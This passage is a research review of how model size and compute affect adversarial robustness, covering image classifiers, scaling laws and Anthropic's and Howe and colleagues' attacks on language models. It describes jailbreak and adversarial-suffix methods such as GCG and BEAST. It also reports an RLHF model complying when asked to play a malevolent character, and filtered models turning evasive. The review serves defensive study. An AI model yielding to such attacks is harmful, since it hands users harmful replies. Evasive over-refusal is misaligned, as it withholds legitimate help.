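Merely fitting $n$ labels takes about $n$ parameters. By the formula, a network of that size must have a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{d}$, and reducing the constant to order 1 takes about $nd$ parameters. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, these counts are about 50,000 and 150 million parameters.

The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value almost everywhere. Suppose half the labels are +1 and half are −1, at random. For at least one of the two labels, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ then matches that label with probability of only about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The probability that it matches all $n$ labels is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions,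 so the chance that at least one of them fits all the labels is at most about $e^{\,p - nd/L^2}$, which stays tiny until $p$ reaches $nd/L^2$.

The theorem gives a necessary condition for fitting the training data smoothly, but meeting it is not enough to make a network robust. Gowal and colleagues' 267-million-parameter network exceeds the 150 million mark for CIFAR-10, yet it reached only 57.2% robust accuracy without extra images. The theorem is about fitting training examples, while robust accuracy is measured on new ones. The theorem also applies to the overall size of a change to an image, while the 8/255 limit applies to each pixel value separately, though Bubeck and Sellke believe a similar law holds for that kind of limit.

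They also point out that the theorem no longer applies if training stops before the network starts to fit the noise. Practitioners already stop early, because long adversarial training makes robust accuracy worse. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, doubling the training time from 200 to 400 passes through the data lowered robust accuracy from 50.8% to 50.2%. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one gets around the theorem only if the large network is exponentially large.

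Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with real data in a discussion they call highly speculative. Digit images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters, not far from the range where Mądry and colleagues saw robust accuracy climb. For ImageNet, they assumed an effective dimension roughly 100 times smaller than the 200,000 numbers in an image. The law then requires 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks researchers had trained for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because nobody had trained a large enough network.

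This estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a study that puts it at about 40 for ImageNet. With 14 million images, that would give about 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. Bubeck and Sellke prefer a higher number because data packed into a small region behaves as if it had more dimensions, but nobody has measured how much more.

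Later work has strengthened the mathematics without settling that question. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions of the law that don't assume isoperimetry or that the functions depend smoothly on their parameters, though it still assumes noisy labels. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to further kinds of data and to models with several outputs, and states the constants explicitly. Those constants are weak, with a factor of 1/512 in the lower bound. With CIFAR-10's numbers and the other constants set to 1, the bound rises above 1 only for networks with fewer than about 600 parameters. Estimates such as 150 million parameters therefore depend on how the required number grows with $n$ and $d$, and on the true constants being much more favourable than the proven ones.

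### Adversarial training on web-scale data

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a far larger model than the early experiments had used. Their model, ΔCLIP, follows the design of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. A CLIP model classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class and picking the best match, so it needs no labelled examples of those classes. Earlier robust versions, TeCoA and FARE, were made by giving OpenAI's trained model a short round of adversarial training on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues trained adversarially from the start, on about 1.4 billion images from the web.

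Training had three stages, with larger images and stronger attacks at each: two attack steps per image at 112 × 112 pixels, three at 224 × 224, and four at 336 × 336. The model processed about 5.8 billion attacked images, most of them in the first stage. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The table shows the results on ImageNet, with robust accuracy measured at 4/255 on 1,000 images using two gradient attacks of the kind in AutoAttack.

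| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, no adversarial training | 76.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% |

The gain over the best earlier version is 17.5 points, which Wang and colleagues round to about 20, with almost no loss of clean accuracy compared with the undefended model. The gap was wider on most other image datasets. On photographs of cars, ΔCLIP had 88.0% robust accuracy and FARE had 12.7%. Satellite images were an exception, with 5.0% for ΔCLIP and 11.1% for FARE. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier models overfit ImageNet because their training was short.

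Size accounts for an unknown part of this 17.5-point gain. ΔCLIP has about 990 million parameters, compared with about 430 million for the earlier models, but it was also trained on many more attacked images, at a higher resolution and with improved captions. In the ResNet and WideResNet experiments, doubling a network's size added a point or two. If that carries over, most of the gain came from the amount and variety of adversarial training. A larger network may still be necessary to benefit from that much training, but testing this would require a smaller ΔCLIP trained on the same data, which Wang and colleagues did not train.

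### Larger networks without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, reported that size helps even without adversarial training. They tested 36 published image models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, trained on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The average attack success rate followed

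$$\text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39 \, \log_{10}(\text{parameters}),$$

in percentage points, so a model with ten times as many parameters had a rate about 13 points lower. Larger models usually train on more images, and when Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of size was 12.5 points per tenfold increase and that of data only 0.5. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters.

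The models differ in design and training as well as size, but the DINOv2 family allows a cleaner comparison. Its four models range from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same 142 million images. Attacks succeeded less often against the larger DINOv2 models, and the largest had the lowest attack success rate of all 36 models, 10.3%.

The "attacks" in this study were random shifts in colour, contrast and brightness, semi-transparent patterns laid over the picture, manipulations with objects from another photo collection, blur and similar corruptions, and artistic versions of the same objects. None of them involved searching for a change that would fool the particular model. Many of the changes are far larger than 8/255, but the researchers chose them so that people could still recognise the picture. The study shows that larger models cope better with pictures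 that are unusual or partly hidden. This fits the earlier finding of Ren and colleagues that accuracy on naturally difficult photographs follows general capability almost perfectly.

Optimised attacks give a very different result. Zimmerli and colleagues' sample includes a version of OpenAI's CLIP with 428 million parameters. Wang and colleagues tested a version of that design with a perturbation size of 4/255, and it classified 0% of attacked images correctly on ImageNet and every other dataset they tried. Zimmerli and colleagues say that gradient-based attacks still need to be tested.

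Even for the pattern overlays, targeted training could make up for a model's smaller size. A ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters, trained on pictures with such patterns, came about as close to human accuracy as a DINOv2 model more than three times its size. The human comparison used only six people and 25 pictures at each level of difficulty.

Some apparent gains from size alone also disappear under stronger attacks. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), wider networks without adversarial training resisted simple gradient attacks better than narrow ones. The extra width did not help against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, which treats finding a small harmful change as an optimisation problem. The wider networks still had adversarial examples, but their smaller gradients made these harder for simple attacks to find.

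## Larger language models under adversarial training

The first evidence on how size affects language models' robustness came from attacks that people wrote by hand, without a search procedure.

### Red teaming at three sizes

In red teaming, people attack a system on its developers' behalf to find out how it fails. At the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 US crowdworkers to hold short conversations with an AI assistant and try to get harmful replies out of it. The workers made 38,961 attempts on models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four types:

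- The plain model got one sample conversation to show it how an assistant answers.
- The prompted model got 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies each time, and a separate preference model, trained to score how harmless a reply is, picked the best two.
- The last type went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model's own parameters so that its replies score well with the preference model.

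At every turn of a red-team conversation, a worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. The choices from conversations with the 52-billion-parameter prompted model were used to train the preference model to score harmful replies lower. RLHF was therefore a loose form of adversarial training, because the models learned from conversations that contained attacks, although those attacks had targeted a different model.

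Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. For the other three types the trend with size was flat.

This result depends on how one measures success. Ganguli and colleagues used the preference model's score for the worst reply in a conversation and the worker's own rating of the attack from 0 to 4. The RLHF trend appears in the score, but the workers' ratings show no clear trend with size for any type of model. RLHF trains a model to maximise this score, so good scores are to be expected. Each model also learned from a preference model of its own size, so the larger ones probably had a better preference model as well as more parameters. The workers' ratings avoid this circularity but are noisy. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with each other and the original workers was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

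Rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack at every size, and the largest RLHF model only matched them on the harmlessness score. So larger RLHF models may be catching up with a level that a 2.7-billion-parameter model could already reach by filtering its replies. However, the rejection-sampling models tended to reach that level by being evasive. Anthropic's researchers also found that the RLHF model would comply when asked to play a malevolent character, an attack that did not appear in their crowdworkers' data.

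### Size without safety training

Howe and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers with automatic attacks and tested many more model sizes. They mainly studied Pythia, a family of ten language models that share a design, a training procedure and about 300 billion tokens of training text, so they differ little except in size. Converted into classifiers, these models have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues also tested versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is much more capable than Pythia, but its developers disclose less about how they trained it.

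The models were trained on six classification tasks. In Spam, the model decides whether an email is spam, and in IMDB, whether a film review is positive. In both Helpful and Harmless, it decides in which of two conversations an assistant behaved better. In PasswordMatch, it decides whether a typed password matches a stored one, and in WordLength, which of two words is longer. One attacked WordLength example contains the words "initial" and "smooch" followed by ten tokens of gibberish, although the instructions tell the model to ignore everything after the second word.

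A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tests whether chat models refuse harmful requests, with GPT-4o judging the replies. The classification tasks allow a fairer comparison of sizes because small and large models perform more similarly on them without an attack. On Spam, the smallest Pythia model is at least 98.0% accurate without an attack and the largest at least 99.0%. On StrongREJECT, the corresponding figures are 55.6% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 98.1% for the largest.

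Howe and colleagues used GCG, which searches for suffixes using gradients, and two attacks that need no gradients. RandomToken tries random suffixes until one works or the budget runs out. BEAST builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising candidates at each step.

Before adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, attacks succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks somewhat better on Harmless but not on Spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that size didn't help on Spam because much of Qwen2.5's training text came from larger models, which may have made even the small versions robust enough for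 an easy task.

On StrongREJECT, each Qwen2.5 model was more robust than the next smaller one. These were the chat versions, which had already gone through safety training, so the result fits what Ganguli and colleagues found with RLHF. It doesn't show how size affects robustness without such training.

In a first version of the study, published in July 2024, Howe and colleagues investigated why the trend without adversarial training was so uneven. They took copies of the Pythia models from the last 3% of pretraining (the initial training on general text), turned each copy into a classifier and attacked it. Copies of the same model saved a short time apart differed widely in robustness. This chance variation could outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes that of a tenfold increase. Their explanation is that training can end at any of many solutions that do equally well on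 clean text, that only some of these also resist attacks, and that a model's size has little to do with which one it reaches.

Later comparisons without controlled adversarial training are just as uneven. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests three reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and sentence injection attacks succeeded more often on larger models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tests seven chat models. Larger ones tended to be harder to jailbreak (rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success), but with seven models that could be chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model and 30.8% of the time on a Llama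 model less than half its size. How each company trained its models probably matters more here than size.

### Two versions of the adversarial training result

The results become much more regular with adversarial training. In the June 2025 version of the study, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. The two versions describe the effect of model size on this improvement differently, and they also trained the models differently.

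| | July 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, 7.6 million to 1 billion parameters | Pythia, 7.6 million to 11.6 billion; Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion |
| Rounds | 10 or 30, the same for every size | 60 for the smallest models, 5 for the largest |
| Training examples per round | 2,000 clean, plus 200 more attacked ones each round | 1,000, of which up to 800 attacked |
| GCG iterations per attack | 10 throughout | 8, rising to 64 |
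| Reported effect of size | Larger models improve faster and end up more robust | All sizes improve at comparable rates from where they start |

In the first version, larger models had lower attack success rates at each stage of training, except for one reversal between the two smallest models on film reviews. When Howe and colleagues extended the training from 10 rounds to 30, attack success rates seemed to level off at lower values for larger models.

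In the second version, large models that start with an advantage keep it but do not increase it. Yet Howe and colleagues also conclude there that adversarial training "becomes more and more effective on larger models". These statements are compatible because "more effective" can refer to several quantities that don't all change together.

### Four ways to gain more

In an invented example, a small model and one ten times its size go through the same adversarial training. Attacks initially succeed 90% of the time against the small model and 50% of the time against the large one, which is odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. Each round of training divides the attacker's odds by three for both models. This follows the pattern in the June 2025 version, where the large model starts out more robust and both improve at the same rate.

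| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate before training | 90% | 50% |
| Attack success rate after two rounds | 50% | 10% |
| Rounds needed to reach 10% | 4 | 2 |
| Compute needed to reach 10%, in small-model rounds | 4 | 20 |

The large model needs half as many rounds, and therefore half as many attacked examples, because it starts closer to the target. But it needs five times as much compute, since each of its rounds takes ten times as much. The attack success rate after two rounds alone would suggest that the large model had gained more robustness, although training helped both models equally.

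In both versions of the study, larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach the same robustness. How much this helps depends on where the examples come from. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 each. A conversation costs the same whatever the size of the model trained on it, so a developer who relies on human red-teamers saves money if the model needs fewer examples.

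Adversarial training is more compute-efficient for smaller models. In the first version's setup, four rounds of updates for a 44.7-million-parameter model take about as much compute as eight rounds for one with 17.6 million. Searching for attacks also takes more compute on a larger model, because every candidate suffix has to go through the whole network. In the June 2025 experiments, larger models in both families needed more FLOPs to reach the same robustness.

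The rate of improvement favours neither large nor small models. In the second version, attack success fell at comparable rates for all sizes of Pythia on Spam and all sizes of Qwen2.5 on Harmless. Large models improved faster in the first version, but this may be partly due to its training recipe. Attacked examples made up only about 9% of the training set in the first round and half of it after ten, a much smaller share than in the later recipe. The attacks also stayed at the same strength throughout. Small models may have levelled off early because this training was too weak for them.

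Larger models end adversarial training with a lower attack success rate, but neither version of the paper compares them with small models at equal compute. In the first version, every model size got the same number of rounds, so larger models received more compute. Howe and colleagues noted that they would have to train the small models for many more rounds to show that these could not catch up. The second version gave smaller models more rounds, but not enough to equalize compute. The largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest and got a twelfth of the rounds, so its training still used over a hundred times as much compute.

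It is therefore unknown whether a small model could reach the same level with that much compute. In the invented example it easily would, because the example sets no limit on improvement. Real models may reach a limit. The theory that robust image classifiers need more parameters suggests that very small networks would, but there is no comparable result for spam filters.

### What extra compute gives the attacker

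An attacker can also spend more. Howe and colleagues ran attacks of increasing length and found that the attack success rate rises smoothly with attack compute. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the compute, the relation is approximately

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted for each model. The left side is the attacker's odds. When success is rare, the odds are almost equal to the success rate, so with $a = 1$ an attacker who doubles the compute raises the rate from 1% to about 2%. With $a = 0.5$, the same increase takes four times the compute. The fits show no amount of compute beyond which further attacks stop paying off.

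To compare model sizes, Howe and colleagues measured attack compute as a fraction of each model's pretraining compute. By this measure, larger models usually started out harder to attack, and $a$ was generally smaller for larger Pythia models under GCG on the natural-language tasks. However, size made little difference to $a$ on PasswordMatch and WordLength, and BEAST gained more from extra compute against larger models on Spam.

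Adversarial training makes a given attack much less likely to succeed. An attack on a Pythia spam filter that used about a millionth of pretraining compute worked 50% of the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of it.

### Doubling both budgets

Howe and colleagues tested whether attackers or defenders benefit more from compute. They measured how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% attack success rate on a single input after a given amount of adversarial training. They then plotted attack compute against training compute on logarithmic axes, with one line for each model size. On the Spam task, every line had a slope below 1, meaning that doubling the training compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed.

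Suppose the slope were 0.5. If the defender doubled the training compute, the attacker would need only about 1.4 times as much compute to keep the same success rate. After ten doublings, the defender would be using 1,024 times as much compute and the attacker would need 32 times as much. For a model of fixed size, the attack success rate would therefore rise if both budgets grew at the same pace.

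This is worse for defenders than Gleave's account of the same project in his 2024 talk. He said then that a developer could make an attacker spend twice as much by doubling its own spending on adversarial training, which would be a slope of 1. He already considered the balance "very offense dominated", because the defender had to spend orders of magnitude more than the attacker to begin with.

A rough calculation estimates this gap. The one-billion-parameter Pythia model gets eight rounds of adversarial training with 200 attacks each, and the attacks lengthen from about 15 to 64 iterations. That makes about 63,000 GCG iterations, which account for most of the training compute. In tests of the trained models, the attacker used up to 128 iterations on one input, so the defender used about 500 times as much compute as the attacker. But the defender trains only once, while the attacker runs a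 new attack for each email. Running the 128-iteration attack on 500 emails would take about as much compute as all of the adversarial training.

### How size could favour the defence

For larger models, the lines in this plot shift towards the defender. Howe and colleagues infer that if the shift continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it.

Part of this shift is less useful than it looks. One GCG iteration against a model with ten times as many parameters takes about ten times as much compute, even if the model is no harder to fool. But the defender also runs GCG during training and pays the same tenfold increase. Suppose training uses $m$ iterations in total and the attacker needs $k$ iterations to reach the 2% success rate. With $N$ parameters and a cost of $c$ per parameter for each iteration, the ratio of the two budgets is approximately

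$$\frac{\text{attack compute}}{\text{training compute}} \approx \frac{k \times cN}{m \times cN} = \frac{k}{m}.$$

Model size cancels out, so a larger model improves the defender's position only if it raises $k$, the number of iterations needed to break it, for the same amount of training.

This is why the June 2025 version can report comparable rates of improvement and still find that the balance shifts with size. Larger Pythia models took more attack iterations to break than smaller ones before adversarial training, and they kept that lead during it, which is enough to increase $k$ at every level of training. The slopes below 1 mean that at a given size $k$ grows more slowly than $m$, so a defender can't close the gap by training the same model for longer and has to use larger models instead.

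For the defence to win in the long run, its head start would have to keep growing with model size well beyond 11.6 billion parameters. Larger Pythia models took more iterations to break, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took a similar number before adversarial training. If that also holds after training, the compute needed to attack and to defend larger Qwen2.5 models would grow in the same proportion, and neither side would gain an advantage from scale.

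*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) supports this reading for GCG. It compares the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and finds that breaking the largest with GCG takes 20 times as much compute as breaking the smallest. But the largest model is also about 14 times the size, so if compute per attempt is proportional to size, it takes only about 1.4 times as many attempts. With another attack, JailBroken, the largest model took only 2.8 times as much compute, much less than the increase in size, so larger models may even have needed fewer attempts. Attack success rates were similar across the three sizes for attackers who kept going. These models had their developer's usual safety training, not the adversarial training that Howe and colleagues used, so the comparison is indirect.

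The attacker would also have to keep using the kind of attack the defender trained against. When the attacker inserts the tokens at a different point in the text, the slope is even less favourable to the defender. Gleave said that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit, and he concluded that the balance changes little with size. The compute plots show how much compute an attack takes, but not how much an attacker would be willing to spend on it.

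Howe and colleagues say only that larger adversarially trained models "might give defense the advantage in the long run", and they do not estimate how large a model would have to be for this to happen. At the settings used for the one-billion-parameter model, and with no increase in training, the number of iterations needed to break a single input would have to rise about 500-fold from 128 before the attack took as much compute as the defence.

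## Scaling laws fitted to adversarially trained classifiers

Two groups have fitted formulas that predict an image classifier's robustness from the resources used to train it. Both worked on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit and concluded that more compute brings small gains. The formulas differ at very large training budgets, where robust accuracy can level off in only one of them.

### Robust accuracy as a power of compute

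Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 WideResNets with between 36 and 266 million parameters, which took more than ten thousand GPU hours. They varied the loss (the original one or TRADES), the number of attack steps from 1 to 10, the number of passes through the data, and whether the training set included a million computer-generated images. The most expensive runs used about a hundred times the compute of the cheapest. The researchers divided the runs into 19 bands of compute, kept the run with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each band, and fitted a power law to those:

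$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

The fit has an R² of 0.76, so compute accounts for about three quarters of the variation among these best runs. Debenedetti and colleagues don't say what unit they count FLOPs in, so the formula is only useful for comparing budgets.

Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023, which would raise a model from 70% to 71.6%. Going from 70% to 90% means multiplying accuracy by 1.286, which would take about $1.286^{100} \approx 8 \times 10^{10}$ times the compute.

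That last number is very uncertain. The published exponent has one significant digit, so its true value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, and the multiple of compute anywhere from $10^{7}$ to $10^{22}$. The best of the 320 models reached 60.14%, so even 70% is an extrapolation. The small return per tenfold increase is better supported than any forecast of when accuracy would reach a given level.

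Details of the training code can matter as much as large amounts of compute. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published model that had scored 63.58%, using the same network, loss, attack and data, but got 59.92%. By their formula, closing that gap would take nearly 400 times the compute.

A pure power law also can't show a plateau, the level that predicted robust accuracy approaches as compute grows without limit, because it is a straight line on logarithmic axes and keeps rising. Starting from 70%, this one predicts an impossible accuracy above 100% once compute has grown by a factor of about $3 \times 10^{15}$. A formula needs a constant term to level off. Over a hundredfold range of compute, formulas with and without this term can fit the same points about equally well.

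The formula also does not distinguish between compute used for a larger network, more attack steps, new images or more passes over the old ones. To see which settings mattered, Debenedetti and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on 70% of the runs, and it predicted the accuracy of the rest well. The generated images, the loss and the number of parameters had the most influence. Robust accuracy also rose faster with compute in the runs that used generated images.

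### A law for model size, images and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues gave each resource its own term:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

$L$ is the loss on attacked test images, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term is the part of the loss that a larger network reduces, and the second is the part that more images reduce. Both approach zero but never reach it. $E'$ is the irreducible error, which remains however large $N$ and $D$ become.

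The same form had worked for language models, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and Bartoldson and colleagues wanted up to 100 million without repeats. They made them with diffusion models, programs that turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. Fewer steps give worse pictures, so the researchers could vary quality on purpose. They measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, one runs real and generated images through a standard network, records the network's internal features, and compares the two sets of features:

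$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and the generated images, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the features vary together. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the two sets match on these statistics. One generator scored 35.54 with 5 steps, 6.79 with 7 and 1.82 with 20. Two others scored 1.76 and 1.65.

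Quality changes two of the constants:

$$E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}, \qquad B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}$$

With perfect images (FID 0), the irreducible error is $E = 0.48$ and the coefficient of the image term is $B = 9.89$. The image term has exponent $\beta = 0.23$, the size term has coefficient $A = 6.69$ and exponent $\alpha = 0.24$, and the two quality exponents are $\zeta = -0.28$ and $\epsilon = 0.16$. Because $\epsilon$ is positive, worse images raise the irreducible error. Because $\zeta$ is negative, they also shrink the part of the loss that more images can remove, so adding bad images helps less than adding good ones. Below about two million images, the formula predicts a lower loss with images of FID 1.76 than with perfect ones. No fitted run used fewer than five million images, so this suggests that the formula only describes the range it was fitted to.

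$L$ is the TRADES loss, so a value of 0.48 doesn't mean that 48% of answers are wrong. To turn loss into accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their own runs (R² of 0.98):

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The accuracy here is for a 40-step PGD attack, which usually gives a figure about one point higher than AutoAttack.

The largest run used a network with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images with an FID of 1.65. The size term is 0.059, the image term is 0.075 and the irreducible error is 0.561. These add up to a loss of 0.695, which converts to an accuracy of 73.7%. Scaling can't reduce the irreducible error, which is about four fifths of that loss.

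### Three ways to fit the runs

The training runs covered eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters and up to five dataset sizes, from 5 to 100 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to the results in three ways.

The envelope fit takes the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute and draws a power law through those points. The power law has no term for irreducible error, and each generator's images need a separate fit.

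Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the three-term formula above in two steps. They estimated the five main constants from runs on the best images (FID 1.65), then kept those fixed while estimating $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ from image sets with FIDs of 1.82, 2.48 and 6.79. The formula predicted the losses on two held-out sets. The set at 1.76 was an easy test because it lies between two sets in the fit, while the set at 14.26 was harder because its FID was about twice the highest in the fit. The formula broke down on the worst images, at 35.54.

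The three-term fit left out networks with fewer than 100 million parameters that were trained on more than 10 million good images. Those networks were too small for that much data and did worse than the formula predicted. Including them changed little, moving $E$ from 0.48 to 0.49.

The bottleneck fit handles bad images better. It adds a quality term inside the image term:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q \cdot \text{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta} + E'$$

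As $D$ grows, $B/D$ approaches zero but the quality term remains, so adding low-quality images eventually stops helping. This version fits all seven image sets at once and has its own constants, including $Q = 0.007$ and $\kappa = 0.6$.

The table compares the three fits' predictions at $10^{25}$ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the compute of the largest run.

| Fit | Images | Loss at 10²⁵ FLOPs | Irreducible error |
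|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | FID 1.76 | 0.50 | not in the formula |
| Three-term | FID 1.76 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Bottleneck | FID 1.76 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Three-term | perfect | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Bottleneck | perfect | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the three-term fit, perfect images lower the irreducible error from a loss of 0.56 to 0.48, or about 6 points of accuracy. Unlimited compute beyond $10^{25}$ FLOPs lowers the loss by only 0.05 (from 0.61 to 0.56, or from 0.53 to 0.48 with perfect images), which is about 4 points.

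Bartoldson and colleagues say that the three fits lead to similar conclusions. The fits mostly agree on how to divide a budget, but they disagree about the plateau. The envelope fit predicts a loss of 0.50 on images with an FID of 1.76, which is below the minimum of 0.56 that the three-term fit gives for those images. The two formulas describe the same experiments and differ only at budgets that nobody has tried. The three-term fit could have produced an irreducible error close to zero but didn't, which is some evidence that the floor is real. But the largest runs in the fit should have had a loss of about 0.73, so the estimated irreducible error of 0.48 is far below any loss the fit had to match.

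The bottleneck fit predicts a lower plateau than its irreducible error alone implies. At an FID of 1.76, the quality term adds about 0.07 that more images cannot remove, so the floor is about 0.62 and the plateau is near 79%.

### How to divide a budget

Adversarial training on these networks takes about $7822 \times N \times D$ FLOPs, so with a fixed budget a larger network means fewer images. Making the network 1% larger removes $\alpha$ percent of the size term, and using 1% fewer images adds $\beta$ percent to the image term. The best division is the one where these two changes cancel:

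$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}$$

Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, the size term and the image term should be about the same at the optimum. Solving for $N$ and $D$ shows how each should grow with the budget:

$$N^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.48, and the optimal number of training images as compute to the power 0.52, so when compute doubles, both should grow by a factor of about 1.4. DeepMind found nearly the same split for text in its 2022 study of the language model Chinchilla. For poor-quality images with an FID of 35.54, the envelope fit gives exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for images, because adding more of these images improves the network little.

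The classifier that held the record before this study had 267 million parameters and trained on about 100 million images. The law gives it a size term of 0.064 and an image term of 0.109, so its network was too large for its data. All three fits support this conclusion. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more than three times as many images, which brings the two terms to about 0.085 and 0.082. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier record, and uses less than a third of the compute to classify an image.

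A network smaller than the optimal size takes less compute to run. According to the law, a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute, because extra images make up for the missing parameters. At a quarter of the optimal size, the training compute roughly doubles.

### What the law predicts at larger budgets

When a trainer divides each compute budget optimally, the loss above the irreducible error shrinks in proportion to $\text{FLOPs}^{-0.117}$, so every tenfold increase in compute removes about a quarter of it. The table shows the resulting robust accuracy, calculated from the published constants of the three-term fit and the line that converts loss to accuracy.

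| Training compute (FLOPs) | Images with FID 1.76 | Perfect images |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73.1% | 77.8% |
| 10²³ | 77.4% | 82.8% |
| 10²⁵ | 79.9% | 85.7% |
| 10³⁰ | 82.5% | 88.7% |
| Unlimited | 83.4% | 89.8% |

The plateau near 90% assumes perfect images. With images as good as those in the experiments, the same law levels off between 83% and 84%. Improving the images can also help more than adding compute, since the law predicts slightly higher accuracy for perfect images at $10^{21}$ FLOPs than for images with an FID of 1.76 at $10^{23}$ FLOPs.

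The right-hand column assumes a "perfect" generator, meaning one with an unlimited supply of new pictures that match the real ones. No generator provides that. An FID close to 0 is not enough, because a generator that reproduced the 50,000 real pictures would achieve it without adding anything new.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked images, which they put at about 90%, would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs. That would take 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024 some 3,000 years. By the published constants, the run would train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images of 32 × 32 pixels, and the network would still be nearly two percentage points less accurate than people. For comparison, they estimate that training Llama 7B, a language model from Meta, took about $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs.

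The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. If the irreducible error on perfect images is 0.52, as in the bottleneck fit, robust accuracy levels off at about 87%. The line that converts loss to accuracy was fitted to runs with losses above roughly 0.73, but estimating the plateau requires extending it to 0.48. A slight bend in that line would move the plateau by several percentage points.

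### How far the tests reach

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the law by training new networks at sizes calculated from it. The largest, with 366 million parameters, scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images, a record at the time. The law predicted 73.7% for this run under the weaker PGD attack, which implies about 72.7% under AutoAttack, so the network did about a point better than predicted. One possible reason is that its training data included one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones, while the runs used to fit the law had only generated images.

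Another network scored 71.7% after training on 300 million generated images, each seen once, and no real ones. The earlier record holder had also trained on real images.

These tests support the law close to where it was fitted. The record run used about six times the compute of the largest run in the fit, while the estimate for matching human performance extrapolates by a factor of about four billion.

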